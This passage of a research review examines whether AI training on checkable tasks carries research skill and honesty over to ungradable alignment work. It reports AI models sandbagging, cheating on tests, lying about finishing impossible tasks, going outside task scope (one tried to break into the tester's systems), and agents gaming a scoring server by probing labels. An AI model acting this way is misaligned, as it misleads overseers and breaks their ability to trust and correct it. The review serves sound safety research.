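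*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent method that the models had not seen and could not look up. By a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

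The test became less useful before Owen and Bye finished their report, because newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, so its score mostly reflects memory. The test also used only one held-back paper, which gives a single observation of a model's ability to invent methods, however precise the measurement.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the memory problem with what they call a shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars to work on each of two questions. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

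This comes closer to measuring research ability than an answer key does, but comparing three proxies and an untrained model on ten questions would take 40 papers, each needing days of an expert's time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might prefer their own approach to a different one that works. Automatic scoring can make this bias worse. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) credits only exact matches with results from after the model's cutoff, so a valuable result that nobody expected would count as a failure.

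*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to test the choice of research questions, with a pilot in astronomy. The test scores a question by what scientists later did, so it needs no graders. But scientists can spend decades on a mistaken idea, and a nineteenth-century version of the test would probably have rewarded questions about the aether.

Researchers also have to be sure that a model hasn't seen the answers. The backtesting protocol strictly controls which documents a model can retrieve, but treats what the model remembers from training as an unsolved problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether a model trained on historical text can answer questions about later events. A correct answer suggests that modern text leaked into the training data, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that none did, since the model may fail to recall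 an event that was in its training data.

Comparing a model's scores on older and newer material can help show whether it relied on memory. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tested whether a language model could judge which results mathematicians had chosen to state in a paper's introduction. If the model had relied on memory, it would have done worse on papers posted after its release, but it scored slightly higher on them (0.702, against 0.674 on older papers). However, the older papers often had parts missing, which could have hidden a small effect of memory.

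Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs, because more research has appeared since then. But the laboratory may learn little about transfer in a new model by studying an old, weak one. They also suggest giving a model the notes, drafts and code from a finished project up to some point and measuring how well it continues the work. The working records discussed in the previous section would make this possible for the specialty.

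### Making an ungradable task from one that experts can grade

Some tasks are hard for most people to grade but not for experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using these as stand-ins for tasks that nobody can grade. A laboratory could have people from outside a mature field grade a model's training attempts, and then have experts in that field grade the trained model's answers. If the outsiders' scores rose and the experts' scores did not, the model would have learned to satisfy its graders without getting better at the task.

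Carlsmith describes a way to test AI-assisted grading. Physicists who don't know string theory would use a capable AI to try to reproduce recent results the AI has never seen. If they succeeded, their method might also help specialists whose model knows more than they do.

One weakness of the comparison is that outsiders lack knowledge someone could teach them, while in a young specialty the missing knowledge may not exist yet. A method that helps outsiders catch up with experts might not take experts any further, and the test cannot reveal mistakes that the experts share.

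Planting errors avoids the need for expert agreement, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle flaws into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people find them. But people can only plant mistakes they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect models to make mistakes that people would not. For instance, in an experiment meant to catch a scheming model, a model might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

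A simulated world could supply answers to much larger questions. Carlsmith imagines models forecasting events, or the effects of a policy, in a simple simulated civilisation. Researchers then run the simulation to check the forecasts. They can also rerun it with a different policy, which real history doesn't allow. However, a model might learn the simulator's rules and nothing about societies, and repeated runs of one simulator are far from independent tests.

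### Listing what good work must include

It is often easier to say what would make a paper unacceptable than what would make it good. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose a total of 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists listed conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Some concerned the result and others concerned integrity, such as a requirement that reported numbers match the logs. About half of the projects were exploratory, with no single metric to improve.

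Nine AI agents each wrote one paper for each project. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. The laboratory could write similar conditions for its specialty and test whether a proxy raises the share of papers that meet them.

This test is best for rejecting proxies, because failing a necessary condition is strong evidence that a paper is not good enough, while passing every condition shows only that the paper avoids the listed faults. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to check the conditions, and GPT-6 Astra was also the agent with the best integrity record, passing on 11 of 15 papers. It may just be a better agent, but a model from another family would be a safer grader.

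### Choosing a proxy: an invented example

Suppose the laboratory wants a model that can judge which research directions in its specialty are worth pursuing. It considers three training proxies: predicting the results of experiments, finding planted errors in papers, and solving competition mathematics problems. It trains a copy of the model on each proxy and tests every copy in six established fields, where experts can now say which past research directions succeeded. The table uses invented numbers to show each copy's gain in accuracy over the original model, in percentage points.

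| Test field | Predicting results | Finding planted errors | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Materials science | 9 | 6 | −1 |
| Biology | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Medicine | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Economics | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Political science | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 95% range for the average | 0.8 to 11.2 | 2.5 to 5.5 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| 95% range for one new field | −7.7 to 19.7 | 0.1 to 7.9 | −5.0 to 9.0 |

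Predicting results has the highest average. Its average lead over finding errors is 2 points, with a 95% range from −2.1 to 6.1, so finding errors could easily be the better choice.

The laboratory also cares about one new field more than about the average. The range for a new field is

average gain ± 2.57 × s × √(1 + 1/6)

where s is the standard deviation of the gains across the six fields, and 2.57 is the standard multiplier for a sample of six. For predicting results, s is 4.9, and the range runs from a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 19.7. For finding errors, s is only 1.4, and the whole range is just above zero. A laboratory that mainly wanted to avoid making its model worse would choose finding errors, despite the lower average.

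Even these ranges are too narrow if the fields are not independent. Chemistry and materials science share methods and literature, as do biology and medicine and, to a lesser extent, economics and political science. If each pair counts as one observation, predicting results has three gains: 10.5, 7 and 0.5. The average is still 6, but its 95% range widens to between −6.6 and 18.6, so the laboratory can no longer be confident that this proxy helps.

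The gains from predicting results also fall steadily from chemistry to political science. If the specialty's open questions are more like those in political science, this proxy may be the worst of the three. The table doesn't show how similar they are. The calculation treats the specialty as a random draw from the same population as the test fields, but the laboratory could only include fields where someone can grade the answers, which excludes the specialty.

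In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) work out how many tests such an inference needs. They treat what people want from a model as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own situations, error measure and acceptable error level. A self-driving car, for instance, must drive smoothly on ordinary roads and avoid rare hazards, and doing better at one can't make up for failing the other. Developers train on some requirements and test on others, drawn at random from the same population.

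Suppose a model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by a clear margin. To keep its chance of passing every test to at most δ, it is enough to test

n = 2 · ln(1/δ) / ε

requirements, where ln is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is 60. For a margin of 0.1 on an error scale from 0 to 1, each requirement needs 35 fresh examples, or 2,100 in total. Estimating how much training performance overstates performance on the whole population is harder. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and they prove that in the worst case the number must grow with 1/ε² whatever the method.

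The laboratory has at most six fields to test in. Even with perfect grading, a proxy that fails in 39% of fields would have about a 5% chance of helping in all six. Adding fields that resemble chemistry would not help much because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note, many near-duplicate requirements can leave important parts of a task untested. They also point out that a test used to choose a model can no longer fairly measure that model. The best-scoring of three proxies probably had some good luck, so the laboratory needs fresh fields to estimate how good that proxy is.

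### Using AI help to grade the true task

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people grade work they could not grade well alone. The AI might divide a hard question into easier ones, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If this worked well enough, the laboratory could grade the true task and check directly whether a proxy had transferred.

Oversight that can grade the true task could also be used for training, but Bowkis and colleagues think it may be more efficient to train on a proxy and use oversight only to check the result. Suppose grading one project takes a specialist a whole day, even with AI help. That is too slow for the thousands of attempts that training needs, but practical for 50 test projects. Because the model never trains on these grades, it also has less chance to learn what the graders tend to miss.

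It is uncertain how far AI help can extend human judgement. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the question were divided into parts and AIs debated it. He thinks grading work at the level of top human experts should be much easier than grading work beyond that level. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions into which a problem is divided will still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different, more capable one.

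Their other objection is about combining the answers. In a mathematical proof, if every step is right, the conclusion is too, and current methods such as debate suit arguments of this kind. Research judgements usually rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that each study has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every study fails if it is wrong. Then the chance that they all miss a scheming model is at least 10%.

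Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The diagrams may help, but people can only draw the dependencies they know about. Models that share weights and training data may also share mistakes that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an AI to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to track, but people would then have to trust its choice.

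Kirgis and colleagues' experiment shows a simpler failure to weigh evidence. Their agents revised two papers many times in response to criticism from AI reviewers. The reviewers found many of the flaws that the human authors considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. Both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether the system recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. A laboratory that uses AI reviewers to check a proxy should therefore also test them on papers already known to be good or bad.

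Comparing two proxies is easier than deciding whether a model is safe, because a reviewer that overrates all work by the same amount will still rank the proxies correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the reviewer's mistakes favour one of them. For example, if AI reviewers overrate confident writing, they will favour whichever proxy taught the model to write confidently.

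## Whether effort and honesty transfer along with ability

Suppose training on a proxy gives the laboratory's model real skill at research in the specialty. The specialists still can't grade most of that research, so they depend on the model's conduct as well as its skill. It has to try as hard on their questions as it did on its training tasks, and report what it believes about its results, including its doubts. It also has to behave the same way whether or not it expects anyone to grade the work, because otherwise the specialists couldn't infer from its good conduct on graded tasks how it behaves on ungraded ones.

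### Why ability carries over more easily

Nearly every training task rewards general ability. A model that plans better and notices more of its own mistakes will score higher in mathematics, in programming and even on a badly designed task, since finding a flaw in the scoring also takes skill. Honesty raises the score only where the grader rewards it, and an answer key often doesn't. A model that is stuck on a problem but has a 10% chance of guessing the answer gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and nothing for admitting that it is stuck.

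A capable model can also repair flaws in its ability when it moves to a new field. Suppose training leaves it with a wrong formula for margins of error and a habit of describing results slightly too favourably. In the new field, its simulations will give results that don't match the formula, so the model can find the mistake. It also has a reason to fix the mistake, which gets in the way of whatever it is trying to do. Simulations won't reveal the habit, and the model would drop it only if it already cared enough about honesty.

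This argument leaves open whether honesty transfers when developers do reward it, which several recent experiments have tested.

### Whether the model tries

Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) looks like a lack of ability, so a laboratory might keep adding source domains when the real problem is effort. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how much training it takes to bring out an ability that a model is hiding. They hid the ability themselves, so they knew it was there. They trained each model (about 7 billion parameters in the main experiments) to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

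On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used.

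The recovery sometimes spread, as when demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. When the researchers had locked a model's programming and mathematics together, demonstrations in one could restore the other. This could happen even when the abilities had different passwords. But demonstrations from a domain that the researchers had not locked did not help much. The lock had spread to that domain, so the model performed poorly there too. Demonstrations from a source domain may therefore be a weak substitute for a few from the specialty itself.

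Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a right answer but can't write a good demonstration. It often recovered most of the hidden performance. It did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak model, because too few of its attempts succeeded. The hammer puzzle showed the same limit earlier.

The password experiments are old, and they may make elicitation look easier than it is. In a toy version, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning. The researchers had also trained their models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. A real model might underperform for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

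Researchers have since looked for sandbagging that nobody built in. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites tests from 2025 in which models could underperform on purpose while appearing aligned.

Carlsmith thinks that whether sandbagging succeeds depends on his "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, which is roughly that if a model can do a task and developers can tell good work from bad, they can train the model to do it well. The password experiments give this some support, provided that a few of the model's attempts are good enough to reward. But the hypothesis doesn't apply to the specialty's hardest questions, where nobody can tell good work from bad. The laboratory could rely on it to get full effort on code and statistics, but would need other evidence about effort on the rest.

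### How often models cheat and overclaim

Impossible tasks are a clean test of honesty, because a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest.

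Models also cheat on tasks that they could do properly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Every model sometimes broke the rules or went outside the task's scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, although some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The laboratory therefore can't rely on its model to report whether it did the work honestly.

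Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports results for 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often under a stricter prompt.

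The newest models from some developers do much better on ordinary work. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete such tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the test's 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

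Cheating rates vary widely between models, so a laboratory's choice of model can matter a great deal. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026; in Ukrainian, roughly "OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

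Even the low rates add up over a long project. If a model cheats in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. A single invented measurement early in a project can spoil everything that depends on it.

### Whether conduct worsens as work gets harder to check

A task can be hard to do, hard to check or both, and the evidence is much better on tasks that are hard to do. Bowkis and colleagues say that false proofs, overselling and cheating appear to get worse on harder tasks, and they treat the impossible coding tasks as the extreme case. When AISI misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

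AISI found no clear trend between models' capability and how much they cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. But when a more capable model cheats, people may find it harder to notice.

Long research projects are harder to do and to check than the tasks in Gray Swan's test, and models seem to behave worse on them. In the study of follow-up papers described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity record of any agent but still failed on 27% of its papers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs. The models, standards and length of the work all differ, so the comparison shows only that a low rate on short tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on research.

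Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of checking from the effect of difficulty. Measuring cheating requires somebody who can detect it, so the tasks that are hardest to check are missing from the data. Researchers could give a model tasks of equal difficulty, tell it which half people will grade, and then secretly grade them all. A difference between the halves would show that the model treats work differently when it expects no grading. Finding no difference would be less informative, since the model might suspect a test.

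### Misconduct that spreads

The laboratory could learn more from Gray Swan's results if conduct on small tasks predicted conduct on important ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it does. There is good evidence that misconduct can spread from one kind of task to another.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later studies found that models trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour might give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and training on bad behaviour brings out a bad character that then influences how the model acts everywhere.

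Cheating in training can have a similar effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers taught models how to cheat, then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that also found that learned cheating spread to more serious misconduct. A laboratory that trains its model on flawed checkable tasks may therefore make it more able but less honest in the specialty.

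Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment using medicine instead of code. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far its scores fell. They did the same with a model that had first received reinforcement learning for good conduct (described below). The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | Fall without earlier training for good conduct | Fall with it |
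|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The training made both models worse at medicine, as intended, but it damaged the second model's conduct elsewhere much less. Because the first model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general, and the experiment can't show how much the reward for good conduct added.

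### Good conduct that spreads

The main experiment in that study tested whether good conduct can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of one model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared that model with another that had the same amount of training, all on ordinary data.

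One test case resembles a problem in research. A student has lost the measurements from a laboratory exercise, and the report is due in 45 minutes. The ordinary model suggested including typical values, labelled as illustrative. The model with the extra training told the student not to invent numbers and to hand in an honest but incomplete report.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of conduct and benefit to users, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The gain was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. It also scored higher on graduate-level science questions and on software engineering, so better conduct did not come with lower ability.

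The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a version of the model trained only on conversations about health, which improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct, scores improved significantly on none of the ten tests they repeated, compared with seven under the original reward. Yin and colleagues separated prompts from rewards in a similar way and also found that the choice of reward affected what the model learned. For the laboratory, this means that exposing a model to difficult research situations is probably not enough, and that somebody also has to specify what honest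 behaviour looks like in those situations and reward it.

More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the tests of conduct, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On the cases that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

The model may also have learned to recognise tests. To examine this, Jagadeesh and colleagues separated out 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. This gap doesn't prove that the model behaves better when it notices a test, because the two groups measure different things, but it suggests using the smaller figure to estimate the benefit in real work.

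Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between different tests of alignment was only about 0.11. Honesty, openness to correction and fairness seem to have something in common, but a laboratory can't measure one and infer the others from it.

### Teaching conduct through documents

Synthetic data can pass on a teacher model's traits unintentionally, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Developers can also write synthetic documents to shape a model's conduct on purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models behave the way their training text says AIs behave. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Two were also trained on millions of synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of their training text. The AIs behaved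 well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, and the researchers held out the second set.

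| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which bears on the earlier question of whether to keep alignment research out of training data. The benefit lasted through later training, which was the same for all the models. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples lowered average performance on tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

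These questions, however, measure which of two described actions a model picks. A model could learn from thousands of stories that AIs in such questions choose the good option, and still cut corners in a long coding task.

A follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, looked at this directly. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

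On the multiple-choice questions, the copies scored in the expected order, with smaller differences than before. In conversations, the copies with good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. In tests where the model acts as an agent, including impossible coding tasks, the average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly. The effect of the documents therefore weakened as the tests became less like them.

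The follow-up used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount in the original study, and added them later in training. OpenAI acknowledges that this may not have been enough. Still, training on documents that describe good conduct seems to transfer less widely than rewarding the model's own good conduct. The two OpenAI studies used different models and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

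However, the copy with bad examples did at least as well in conversation as the copy with none, perhaps because later training can more easily discourage misconduct that a model has read about. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests also improved during the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Ordinary training for ability may therefore improve some kinds of conduct, for example by helping a model understand what a rule requires.

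### Whether a roughly honest model stays honest

All these experiments measured conduct on tasks that somebody could grade. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (February 2025), Joshua Clymer gave an argument for trusting models on tasks that nobody can grade. He was replying to the "garbage in, garbage out" objection, which the next section covers.

Clymer proposes that graders score how a model reasons, such as whether it responds properly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would be less tempted to reward agreement if they used questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loans affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several models in slightly different ways. For an important decision, these models would do the equivalent of many months of research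 and debate, then give a combined answer.

Clymer's argument assumes that ability will eventually carry over to harder tasks, because models whose ability doesn't carry over are not yet catastrophically dangerous. The remaining question is whether the models will report what they find. Clymer admits that the training rewards reasoning that looks good to people, so models might tell people what they want to hear. He argues that relying on the models is no worse than relying on the researchers they replace, provided the models start out mostly earnest and no more inclined to flatter than those researchers, and stay that way as the work gets harder. They might stay that way by monitoring each other and correcting or reporting any problems.

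In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen disputes the idea that models are either earnest or secretly working against their developers. He thinks most trained models will fall between the two. A model may have no settled idea of what it wants, or its goals may depend on its surroundings, as a status-seeker's do. Gillen doubts that a group of such models would steer each other back towards what the developers intended.

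Clymer answers that people have the same failings, but human institutions have tended to improve over time. He also thinks developers can make models more reliable than most people, since Claude already seems to care more about the law than most people do. Gillen replies that many groups of people, if asked to solve alignment, would eventually drift into doing something else. People's goals at least change in familiar ways, as when a lawyer becomes a monk, but nobody has much experience of how an AI's goals might change, and its law-abiding behaviour now is weak evidence about that.

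Gillen's other main objection is that training a model to look like a careful reasoner will produce reasoning that looks careful, and graders need time and expertise to tell whether it is. Clymer answers that a model that really tries to improve its work will look for subtle mistakes and find at least those that people would find. But they disagree about whether the model really tries, so this answer works only if Clymer's starting condition holds.

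Gillen argues that developers would have to stop a model from distinguishing original research from work that people know how to evaluate. This could mean withholding so much knowledge that the model would be of little use for many kinds of research.

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password experiments, replies that models could be useful without people having to defer to them. If they were cheap and fast enough, models that can do week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might speed up safety work five- to tenfold. Greenblatt guesses that a huge amount of fairly ordinary research, done very well at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Gillen thinks this is too optimistic, partly because the different safety methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

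The later experiments give each side some support. Rewarding honesty in health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks, which makes it more plausible that conduct can transfer to tasks a model wasn't trained on. But the models in AISI's tests often failed to admit cheating, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on models reporting problems. Either way, the laboratory can use Greenblatt's distinction by having a model write code and run experiments that people check, while specialists judge what the results mean.

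### The danger of waiting for more general models

The laboratory could also wait. If transfer improves as models become more general, a later model may do research in the specialty well without any special training. But Carlsmith warns that such a model may have to be much more powerful, and so more likely to scheme. The laboratory would then have the ability it wanted but more reason to doubt the model's effort and honesty.

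Waiting for solutions from other sciences could also take too long. Carlsmith expects strong commercial pressure to find ways to evaluate work in fields such as biology, and these might help with alignment research too. But companies may automate research on AI capabilities first, in which case the solutions would arrive when models are already very powerful.

This makes earlier models more attractive. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of that time were scheming. If models capable of expert alignment research arrived soon, he expected them to be built in similar ways, so they might not scheme either. Developers could also give these models limited tasks that don't require them to have long-term goals of their own.

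If a model might be scheming, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan, such as slowing development. Failing that, he would use the model only temporarily and only for research that people can check thoroughly enough to catch deliberate sabotage, with the aim of learning how to rule out scheming in later models. This restriction would exclude judgements that nobody can grade, the part of the specialty's research where the laboratory most needed transfer.

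## How far general training has gone in AI and alignment research

Developers have begun to delegate the parts of AI research that people can check to AI models. AI research is a good test of general training because its literature is recent and its tasks range from raising a single score to arguing about questions that no experiment can settle. Several groups tested AI agents on such tasks in 2026. None of these tests isolates transfer, since the companies don't publish how much AI research their models trained on, but together they show where general models succeed and where they still fail.

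### Research with a score to raise

Anthropic started with the problem of training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

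Each agent had its own workspace, where it could train models, and a forum for sharing findings. The agent sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels, and the server returned a PGR, which is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the fully trained student that a method closes. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data.

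For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

This comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so some of their score may come from picking whatever happened to do well on that test. In one extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

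The researchers therefore tried the agents' two best methods on new data, which involved judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. That method relied heavily on what the student could already predict without training, and the student was much weaker on code.

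One of the agents' other methods shows how such dependence arises. It compares the supervisor's label with the untrained student's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor says that response A is better, and it is right about 70% of the time on comparisons like this one. If the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the method now favours B. It then trains the student on the corrected labels, estimates the supervisor's reliability again, and repeats. But if the student has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the result is 0.7 and the supervisor's label stands.

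Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit these preferences well enough, since they asked only for a one-letter answer. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but its performance gap recovered (PGR) on the original task was 0.78, well below the best result.

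The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

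A laboratory with a new specialty could use the finished methods but would struggle to repeat the search. The server needed correct labels to calculate PGR, and the laboratory has few for its hardest questions. It could instead run the search in a field with known answers and transfer the resulting method, though the results on code and on Sonnet 4 show that this may fail. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents to evaluate "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project.

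### Ten known alignment failures

Public benchmarks already measure many kinds of misbehaviour, and AI agents can use them to score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten of these failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents retrained open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

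A separate evaluator scored the results on three to five benchmarks. For each one,

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. A monitor also rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

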